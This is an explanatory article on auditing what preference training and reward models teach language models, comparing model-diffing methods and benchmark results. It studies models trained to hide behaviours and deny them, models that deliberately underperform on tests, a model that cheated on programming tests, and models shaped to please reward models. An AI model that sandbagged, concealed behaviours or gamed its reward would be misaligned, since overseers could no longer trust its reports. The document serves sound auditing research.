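The auditor can then run the same pairs through the two language model checkpoints. If β is 0.1, a score gap of 0.5 should correspond, at the optimum, to a gap of 5 between the log ratios of the two whole responses. The measured gap may well be smaller, but it should have the same sign. If it's close to zero, the language model probably didn't learn the preference. If the log ratios favour lists and the reward model doesn't, the cause is more likely to be something other than the reward model, such as supervised fine-tuning or a penalty in the training code.

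Matched pairs can also separate a word's effect on the score from the effect of the text after it. In the earlier example, an auditor couldn't tell from the two checkpoints whether the reward model rewarded "Sure" or the lists that followed it. The auditor can delete the word and score the list again with the reward model. If the score doesn't change, the reward model is rewarding the list.

Making good pairs is harder than scoring them. A short program can strip out asterisks without changing anything else, but adding a particular word to a text may make the text worse. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) tested whether people prefer scientific abstracts that contain words ChatGPT overuses. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each abstract, one that had to include several of these words and one that had to avoid them. Requiring a word like "surpasses" makes an abstract worse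 if the paper doesn't compare results. The 201 participants had no clear preference overall, which Juzek and Ward attributed partly to the forced wording.

Alternatively, one can sample hundreds of natural versions of the same text and choose two that differ in the suspected words. This avoids forced wording, but the two versions may also differ in other ways. Control pairs that differ only in something irrelevant help show how much scores vary after any rewrite. The study of abstracts included such pairs, with none of the suspected words in either version, and participants chose between them about evenly.

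The average can also hide variation between prompts. A reward model might score bullets higher than prose in a recipe but score the two equally in an explanation, so it's worth splitting the results by type of prompt. Finding out whether the reward model overvalues lists requires people to judge the same pairs, as they did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an overused word to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed several uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

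The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and the second investigation started by looking at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. This didn't yet show that the reward was the cause, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language and could have produced the mentions on their own.

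OpenAI then checked how each reward signal had scored responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning, comparing those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the responses with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that goblins turned up more often in tasks with higher scores. But the responses differed in more than the word "goblin". A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word and scoring the response again would have helped show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playfulness. OpenAI reports how often the difference in reward was positive, but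 not how large it was.

The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. OpenAI tracked mentions of "goblin" during training with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Suppose the word went from 10 to 40 uses per million words with the instructions and from 1 to 4 without them. The log of the ratio would be 1.39 in both. Someone comparing two checkpoints on ordinary prompts could have found the rise, but neither that rise nor a comparison of the two conditions would have shown that the reward applied only to Nerdy responses. OpenAI could locate the source because it had the reward signals and the training responses.

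Later training made the origin harder to trace. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without a Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. If a model picks up a word in supervised fine-tuning, the word is already common in the reference model, so a comparison that starts from the reference model could show no rise, even though the reward used to train an earlier model caused the habit.

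The search of the data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so a single suspicious word may belong to a larger group. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and finding out which words belong to the group requires some reading in context.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention the creatures. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the model's use of creature words came from that reward, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

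### Counting tokens in the preference pairs

An auditor who has no reward model can check whether the tokens that training made more likely were also more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Huang and Goyal (2025) made this comparison in *DCRM* for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 60,000 prompts. For every prompt, the chosen response came from a Gemma model and the rejected response came from a weaker Mistral model.

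For each token, they divided its count in a response by the response's length and averaged the result over all responses. They did this for the chosen and rejected responses and for the model's own answers before and after training. They classify five of the ten tokens that increased most in the model's answers as emoji. Most of the others were formatting marks, such as the asterisks used for bold text and bullets. Many of the same tokens were also much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. After training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-corrected win rate rose slightly.

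Llama 2's tokenizer encodes characters that aren't in its vocabulary as a series of bytes, and Huang and Goyal treat these byte tokens as emoji. But their example, 0A, is a line break. Decoding such tokens before interpreting a readout can prevent this mistake.

In a second experiment, Huang and Goyal trained the same model on school maths problems, with human solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. The human solutions contained more digits, and after training the model wrote more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The pairs rewarded whatever distinguished human solutions from the model's. No judges had compared them, but someone reading a readout might have wrongly concluded that judges liked digits.

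In ordinary preference data, too, a habit can be more common among chosen responses even if the reward model doesn't reward it. When Huang and Goyal used a reward model to choose between Gemma and Mistral responses, about 70% of the chosen ones came from Gemma, so any habit of Gemma's would be more common among them. If the data record which model wrote each response, the auditor can repeat the count using only pairs written by the same model.

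Dividing by length also makes the stop token appear rarer in chosen responses if they are longer than rejected ones, because every complete response has exactly one stop token.

To check a suspected token against the preference data, the auditor finds the pairs in which only one response contains it and calculates how often that response was chosen. If there are 400 such pairs and the response with the token was chosen in 240, the share is 60%, which is four standard errors above an even split. This is strong evidence of an association if the auditor tested only that token, but much weaker if it came from a search through 100,000 tokens. If all of those tokens occurred often enough to test, about six would be at least that many standard errors from an even split by chance alone. A readout helps because it narrows the search to a few dozen tokens before anyone looks at the pairs.

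Huang and Goyal also compared whole responses. They had a language model name the three most noticeable differences between the two responses in a pair, such as tone, honesty or helpfulness. They did this for 200 pairs from the training data and 200 pairs of answers from before and after training, and the kinds of difference had similar distributions in both sets. This approach could detect a preference for vague answers, which no specific tokens indicate.

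### Why models overuse "delve"

Chatbots still choose words differently from people, though Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that recent Claude models have moved closer to human writing while GPT models have moved further away. Such habits are much easier to measure than to explain. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of the overuse of phrases like "not this but that", suggests that human feedback is probably the main cause. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it didn't compare models before and after alignment training.

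"Delve" is the most thoroughly investigated word. In a 2024 study, Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common since 2020 without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They found 21, including "intricate", "underscores" and "delves", which had risen from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words.

They then looked for a cause and found that the words weren't especially common in news, Wikipedia or other likely sources of training data. The words also weren't especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian annotators. A comparison of Llama 2 with its chat version pointed to fine-tuning or human feedback as the cause. All the abstracts were more predictable to the chat version than to the base model, and the difference was larger for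 those that ChatGPT had written.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared word counts, much as a token readout compares probabilities. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused, 28 were more frequent in the instruction-tuned model's continuations than in the base model's. The largest relative increase was for "nuanced", from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words.

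The comparison also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning. Its percentages are unreliable for rare words, since 0.6 occurrences per million is only one or two in about two million words. "Radar" rose from 0.6 to 16.4 per million and made the top ten because a few of the abstracts were about radar, and the instruction-tuned model stayed on the subject while the base model didn't.

To test whether people prefer these words, the researchers generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how many of the words it contained and how much each word had increased, then selected 30 pairs whose versions had similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more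 of the words 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for this result is weaker than the researchers suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in total. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the very large test statistic they report from it compares 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

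If the preference is real, a reward model that learned it exactly would score the version with more of these words about 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal language model would make that version 2.6 times more likely, relative to the other, than it was before training. The annotators' preference could therefore be too slight for anyone to notice and still give the language model a visible habit.

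The result for "nuanced" suggests that the top of a list can be misleading. The word had the largest increase of any, but participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that participants may have recognized the word as typical of AI. The annotators who trained the model might have reacted differently, and a reward model's scores might differ too. The 30 pairs are public, so anyone with a reward model can score them.

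## Other ways of comparing models, and when to use them

A token readout is quick to make, but someone still has to interpret the list of words it returns. Other model-diffing methods return whole responses, internal features or plain-language descriptions. Their developers have tested most of them on planted facts and behaviours, so there is little direct evidence of how well they reveal what a reward model rewards.

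### Exaggerating the difference

Logit difference amplification uses the same subtraction as a token readout, but generates text from the result. The interpretability company Goodfire introduced it in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At each step, both models compute logits for the same context, and the software samples the next token from

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}),$$

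where α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. It then adds the token to both models' contexts and repeats the calculation.

Goodfire tested this on versions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that it had fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Training on bad advice can make a model give harmful answers about other subjects too, but such answers are rare if most of the advice was good. When 5% of the advice was bad, another language model judged 1 in 10,000 answers to a question about an unhappy marriage to be harmful. Amplification with α at 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary responses or 90 amplified ones.

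A second experiment followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Before this training, the model refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party all 50,000 times. Afterwards it complied once in 100 attempts. Only 5% of the way through training, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25. The experiment used only one prompt, and many of the responses labelled harmful were mild insults such as "Your birthday is meaningless". Still, it shows that amplification can reveal a side effect long before it appears in ordinary responses.

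The theory of preference training suggests that amplified text might show an auditor what training on the same reward model would have produced with a weaker KL penalty. For single-token responses, amplifying the difference between the reference model and the optimum gives exactly the model that would be optimal if β were divided by 1 + α. For longer responses the match is only approximate, because the value of each context also depends on β. In the earlier example where "Sure" led to lists, an α of 1 raises the word's probability from 0.65 to 0.78, while training with half the β would have raised it to 0.81.

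Amplification could therefore make a slight length bias easy to see. For the model whose chance of stopping after each sentence fell from 0.10 to 0.08, setting α to 3 would lower the chance to 0.04 and lengthen the average response from 12.5 sentences to 25. About 25 responses each from the reference model and the amplified one would show the change as clearly as 300 each from the two ordinary models.

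The method exaggerates accidental effects of training just as much. In the bystander example, DPO had raised the bystander token's probability from 0.06 to 0.42 by the third row of the table, although no preference pair contained the token. Amplifying that difference with α at 1 raises the probability to 0.87.

Goodfire warns that amplified samples overestimate how common a behaviour is. The right α depends on the size of the logit differences. The OLMo experiment used an α of 20. A value that works early in training may produce incoherent text later, when the differences have grown. Kocher and colleagues point out that some changes would need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent before they appear. If a token rises in probability from one in 100 million to one in 10 million, an α of about 5 is needed to raise it to 1%. At that strength, every other difference between the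 models is six times its normal size. A ranked list avoids this problem because it doesn't require sampling the token.

### Generating text from a vague opening

Contrastive decoding diffing uses almost the same formula to recover the specific facts a model learned in fine-tuning. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) leave out the chat template and start the text with either nothing or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). They generate ten continuations from each of these five openings, with α set to 1. To keep the text sensible, they allow only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the trained model's most likely token.

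Contrastive decoding diffing was tested on 20 models, each trained on documents about one of five sets of false facts. For each one, a language model read the 50 continuations and described what the model had learned, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as an exact number or a drug's name. Contrastive decoding diffing averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens, which reads hidden states, averaged 2.4 overall. This scale favours methods that recover details, since a correct description of the general subject couldn't score above 2.

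Amplification mattered most for the larger model. With α at 0, which means sampling from the fine-tuned model alone, the average score was 3.71 for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters but 1.82 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. The default settings raised these to 4.31 and 3.49. On models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the method took an average of 17 seconds on one GPU, compared with 48 minutes for the Activation Difference Lens.

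The continuations also contained things the researchers hadn't meant to teach. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the continuations for all five subjects, because the language model that wrote the training documents kept reusing her name. She was in 25–56% of the documents for four of the subjects, but only 0.5% of those about cake baking, yet 49% of the cake-baking continuations mentioned her. An auditor therefore can't infer how common something was in training from how often it appears in amplified text.

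A model trained on documents can reveal their subject without a prompt, but a preference for lists might appear only when the model answers a question. To look for reward model biases, an auditor should restore the chat template and use real prompts, which makes the method almost the same as Goodfire's. The probability threshold can also make the amplified text too long, even if training did not change how the model stops. For example, if the most likely next token has a probability of 0.5 and the stop token has 0.04, the threshold removes the stop token and the response has to continue.

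Adversarial decoding, a third method of this kind, brings up tokens that are normally too unlikely to be sampled, according to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. It can also work without the earlier checkpoint, by using a reference prompted to behave safely, which helps when a company has released only the finished model. But comparing a model with a prompted reference shows how an instruction changes its behaviour, which may have little to do with what preference training changed. If the instruction were "answer briefly in plain prose", for example, lists would probably stand out in almost any chat model.

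### Averaging the change in hidden states

The Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needs access to the models' internal values. It runs both models on 10,000 random texts, subtracts their hidden states at the middle layer, and averages the differences at each of the first five positions. It then converts the resulting vectors to tokens with the logit lens or Patchscope, a related method that inserts a vector into a prompt and records what the model predicts next. It also adds the vectors to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while that model answers ordinary questions, and the answers start to resemble the training data.

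The method was tested on 33 models with narrow training, such as training on false facts or risky financial advice. An investigator model that was given the results and could send five prompts to both the original and the trained model identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, an investigator identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

One of the 33 models had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers. The method returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the investigator identified the preference without prompting the model. It's encouraging that an average over unrelated text can reveal a preference, but the test included only one model of this kind.

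The same researchers give strong reasons to doubt that this would work after ordinary preference training. They suspect the traces come from overfitting. When every training document has the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even in unrelated text. In two of three model families, removing this constant change made the models better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the investigators' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Chat tuning left few or no traces.

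Averaging over the first five tokens of web pages is also a poor way to detect a preference for lists. Such a preference should change the hidden state mainly where a list might begin, and averaging over other positions would hide the change. Kocher and colleagues' method was more successful than this one when the training data were diluted, but their test also used a planted subject.

### Features of the hidden states

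An average summarizes the effect of training in a few vectors, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the hidden states into thousands of parts. The autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognizable, such as a mention of chemistry or the start of a list.

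A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature has a long vector in the trained model and a vector near zero in the reference model, training probably created it. The researcher then names the feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Crosscoders can detect a concept that no particular word expresses, but they take much more work than a token readout because someone has to train the dictionary on a large amount of text. The names are also a matter of judgement.

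Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders on a pair of models that comes closest to the situation in question. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, with a version that had received further training with SimPO. SimPO learns from preference pairs, like DPO, but its loss has no reference model. These are the changes they report in the features they sorted by category:

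| Category | Change |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +151.7% |
| Multilingual capabilities | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| The model's references to itself | −44.1% |
| Management of hallucinations | −68.5% |

An auditor would want to know about the fall in features for managing hallucinations, because reward models often prefer confident answers, and training against one could weaken whatever makes a model admit that it doesn't know. But the 68.5% drop is in features, and doesn't mean that the model hallucinates 68.5% more. The result also doesn't show whether the preference pairs favoured confidence or the drop was a side effect. A token readout on the same two models would show whether hedges such as "perhaps" also became less likely, and reading the preference pairs would show whether judges had chosen answers without them.

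Developers have also compared a production model's internal features across training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concludes that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios grew more salient during training and affected some of its behaviour. The researchers combined model diffing with experiments that inhibited the relevant features, which gives stronger evidence than only finding features that changed. They don't know how the effect works, and the evaluation wasn't designed to test whether a reward model caused the changes.

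An auditor who has the reward model can apply a sparse autoencoder to it directly. A typical reward model computes its score from the final hidden state $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant. If the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, the score is approximately

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}.$$

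Each term is one feature's contribution. If a feature for lists has a strength of 2 in some response and $w \cdot d_i$ is 0.5, it contributes one point. Like scoring every token in the vocabulary, this ranks what the reward model scores highly, but it works on complete, natural responses and can include features such as vagueness or flattery.

The ranking is useful only if the features are named correctly. A feature that seems to stand for lists might also respond to long answers. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the hidden state perfectly, and the calculation is simplest at the last layer, where the features may be harder to interpret. Matched pairs of answers, one with a list and one without, are a good way to check whether the feature's contribution is real. No common benchmark compares this approach with token readouts on reward models with known biases.

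### Simplifying the weight difference

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. Applied to the difference between two models' weights, it gives

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots,$$

where the singular values σ measure the strength of each part and are sorted from largest to smallest. The method in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the first part of every weight difference, adds it back to the original model, and asks the result whether it has any unusual habits.

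The researchers developed it for models trained first to have a hidden behaviour and then to deny it. They noticed that most weight differences in these models had one dominant part. They guessed that this part held the behaviour and the weaker ones held the denial, so removing the weaker parts might make the model confess. They call this explanation speculative, and the experiments don't test it directly.

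The models came from Anthropic's AuditBench. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The method identified the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts on the document-trained models, but only 18–38% on the conversation-trained ones. A likely reason is that the method depends on confession. Before they learned to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%.

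This is a serious limitation for preference training. Preference pairs normally don't describe the judges' tastes, so they are more like example conversations than documents. A model that has learned from such pairs to write lists may not have learned any statement about lists that it could repeat. The auditor could instead give the simplified model ordinary prompts and count the lists in its responses, but there is no particular reason to expect the strongest part to contain a preference for lists.

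The researchers also tried the model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models. Keeping one part of each weight difference revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three revealed three of them. With three parts, the investigator also began to suggest that the behaviour was related to reward models. The investigator could make only ten guesses, so it could not have found all 52. The weight differences in this model were spread over more parts, as one might expect from training on many beliefs. Ordinary preference training also changes many behaviours, so its weight differences may be similarly spread out.

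### Training a model to describe the change

Another way to make a weight difference readable is to train the model to explain it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which uses many fine-tuned models with known changes to train a single adapter that makes each model describe its own change. Someone can then attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base and ask what is different about it. The paper demonstrates this for hidden behaviours and newly learned facts.

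In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a larger scale. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have behaviours such as mentioning tide pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest house. They then trained an adapter to report these behaviours and used DPO to make it favour accurate reports over invented ones. In a separate experiment with Qwen models, the share of correct reports on new behaviours rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion.

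The adapter was also tested on the model with 52 planted beliefs. Over 100 general questions, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and only two without it. The adapted model never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the purpose behind all of the behaviours.

This model comes closest to a common test of the methods covered here. The token lists from *Diff Mining* had matches for about 19 of the 52 beliefs, but many matches were only for a setting, such as a programming language. The adapter's output had to include the behaviour itself, so its 16 matches are more informative. The SVD method found three beliefs, with at most ten guesses. These numbers are hard to rank because the methods were scored differently. Also, most of the training that planted the beliefs used documents rather than preference pairs.

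Adapters can also report behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately performed badly on certain tests. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from these models, but also in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. An auditor should therefore test a description such as "I prefer bulleted lists" before accepting it, as they would test a hyphen at the top of a readout.

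To look for reward model biases, one could train an adapter on models that were each preference-trained with a known bias, for example towards long answers or emoji. This would be expensive to set up, but a developer who often trains new versions of the same base model could reuse the adapter. No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind.

### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench gives each method the same kind of task. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to a model with one hidden behaviour, with or without an extra tool, and makes ten guesses. Anthropic reports the share of attempts in which one of the guesses was right. The main comparison doesn't include any tool that compares two models, so these results show mainly how much an auditor can learn from one checkpoint:

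| Tool given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Another model writes text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes the openings of the target's responses | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's hidden states towards honesty | 22.3% |

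The best tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall, with some exceptions. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 8 of 16 attempts with the sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat. Three other tools did better still, succeeding in 14 or 15 attempts.

Useful evidence didn't always help the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The same could easily happen with a token readout. Someone who sees hyphens and line breaks in one still has to think to ask for a short answer and check whether the model writes a list anyway.

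The type of training made at least as much difference as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations. The hardest group had then learned not to confess from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points for that group. Preference training also teaches by example, so its effects may be closer to those of the hardest group.

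Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate for their adapter, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. In Anthropic's revised results, its best tool scores 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The SVD experiment used a stronger investigator, GPT-5, and a fixed set of questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with either of these sets of results. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding matched the SVD method on the benchmark. None of these comparisons includes results for contrastive decoding diffing, the Activation Difference Lens or crosscoders.

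The benchmark may also be easier than a real audit. Anthropic notes that its models were trained narrowly on an explicit behaviour, and that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) distinguishes seven of the models from the original Qwen3-14B with a different kind of method, which trains 3–25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form then shows it more readily than one that doesn't. This might help to confirm a bias, but only one that the auditor already suspects, because the method needs a behaviour to train on.

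Simply reading both models' responses is a strong alternative to all of these methods. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) had a language model look for differences between two models' behaviour. It did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and it usually described the differences in more abstract terms. That could help with biases such as vagueness, which aren't tied to particular tokens. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* found that when the change was subtle, automated investigators did better with access to two models than with only one. But on a model with a secret behaviour, they found real differences from the base model without finding the secret.

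### Choosing a method

The table compares what an auditor needs to use each method and what the method provides. It lists the resources each method takes relative to running a token readout on the same models.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it returns | Tested on preference-trained models? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses with a language model | Responses from both models | Low | Descriptions of differences | Similar comparisons, yes | Misses rare changes |
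| Logit difference amplification | Full logits from both | Low to moderate | Exaggerated responses | Not with a known reward model bias | Exaggerates side effects |
| Contrastive decoding diffing | Full logits from both | Low to moderate | Text like the training data | No, only other fine-tuning | Leaves out chat prompts |
| Adversarial decoding | Logits; can work without the earlier checkpoint | Low to moderate | Responses with normally hidden tokens | Only on planted behaviours | A prompted reference can mislead |
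| Activation Difference Lens | Internal values of both | Moderate | Tokens and steered responses | Chat tuning left few or no traces | Works mainly on narrow training |
| Crosscoder | Internal values of both | High | Features that changed | Yes, with SimPO | Depends on how people name features |
| SVD truncation | Both sets of weights | Low | A simplified model to question | Only on planted behaviours | Relies on confession |
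| Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters | Weights, and many models with known changes | Very high at first, then low | A description in words | Only on planted behaviours | Reports things that aren't there |
| Sparse autoencoder on the reward model | The reward model's internal values | High | Features that raise the score | Examines the reward model instead | Features may be misnamed |

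An auditor who has access only to output probabilities should make a token readout on chat prompts and measure the groups of tokens for length and formatting. The auditor can then generate amplified responses to the same prompts to see what the highest-ranked tokens lead to. If "Sure" is near the top and the amplified responses contain far more lists, the auditor should test lists as well as the word. Some services return probabilities for only a few tokens at each position, which rules out proper amplification. It's then better to collect a few hundred ordinary responses from each model, count the suspected features and have a language model look for others.

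Someone with both sets of weights should still begin by looking at which tokens became more likely, because none of the internal methods has done better at finding a reward model's biases. SVD truncation is easy enough to try, particularly if the trained model is an adapter, but finding nothing would mean little. The Activation Difference Lens makes sense if the training data might have been narrow. A crosscoder is worth training mainly when the responses have clearly changed in a way that the tokens don't explain, such as a new tendency to agree with users. If someone has already trained an introspection adapter for the same base model, using it takes little extra work.

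An auditor who also has the reward model should spend most of their effort testing it directly. They can use a readout and a few amplified responses to find possible biases, then use matched pairs to test each one against the reward model's actual score. A sparse autoencoder could suggest biases that the language model hasn't learned yet, but it takes less work to start by scoring a few hundred ordinary responses and reading the ones with surprisingly high scores.
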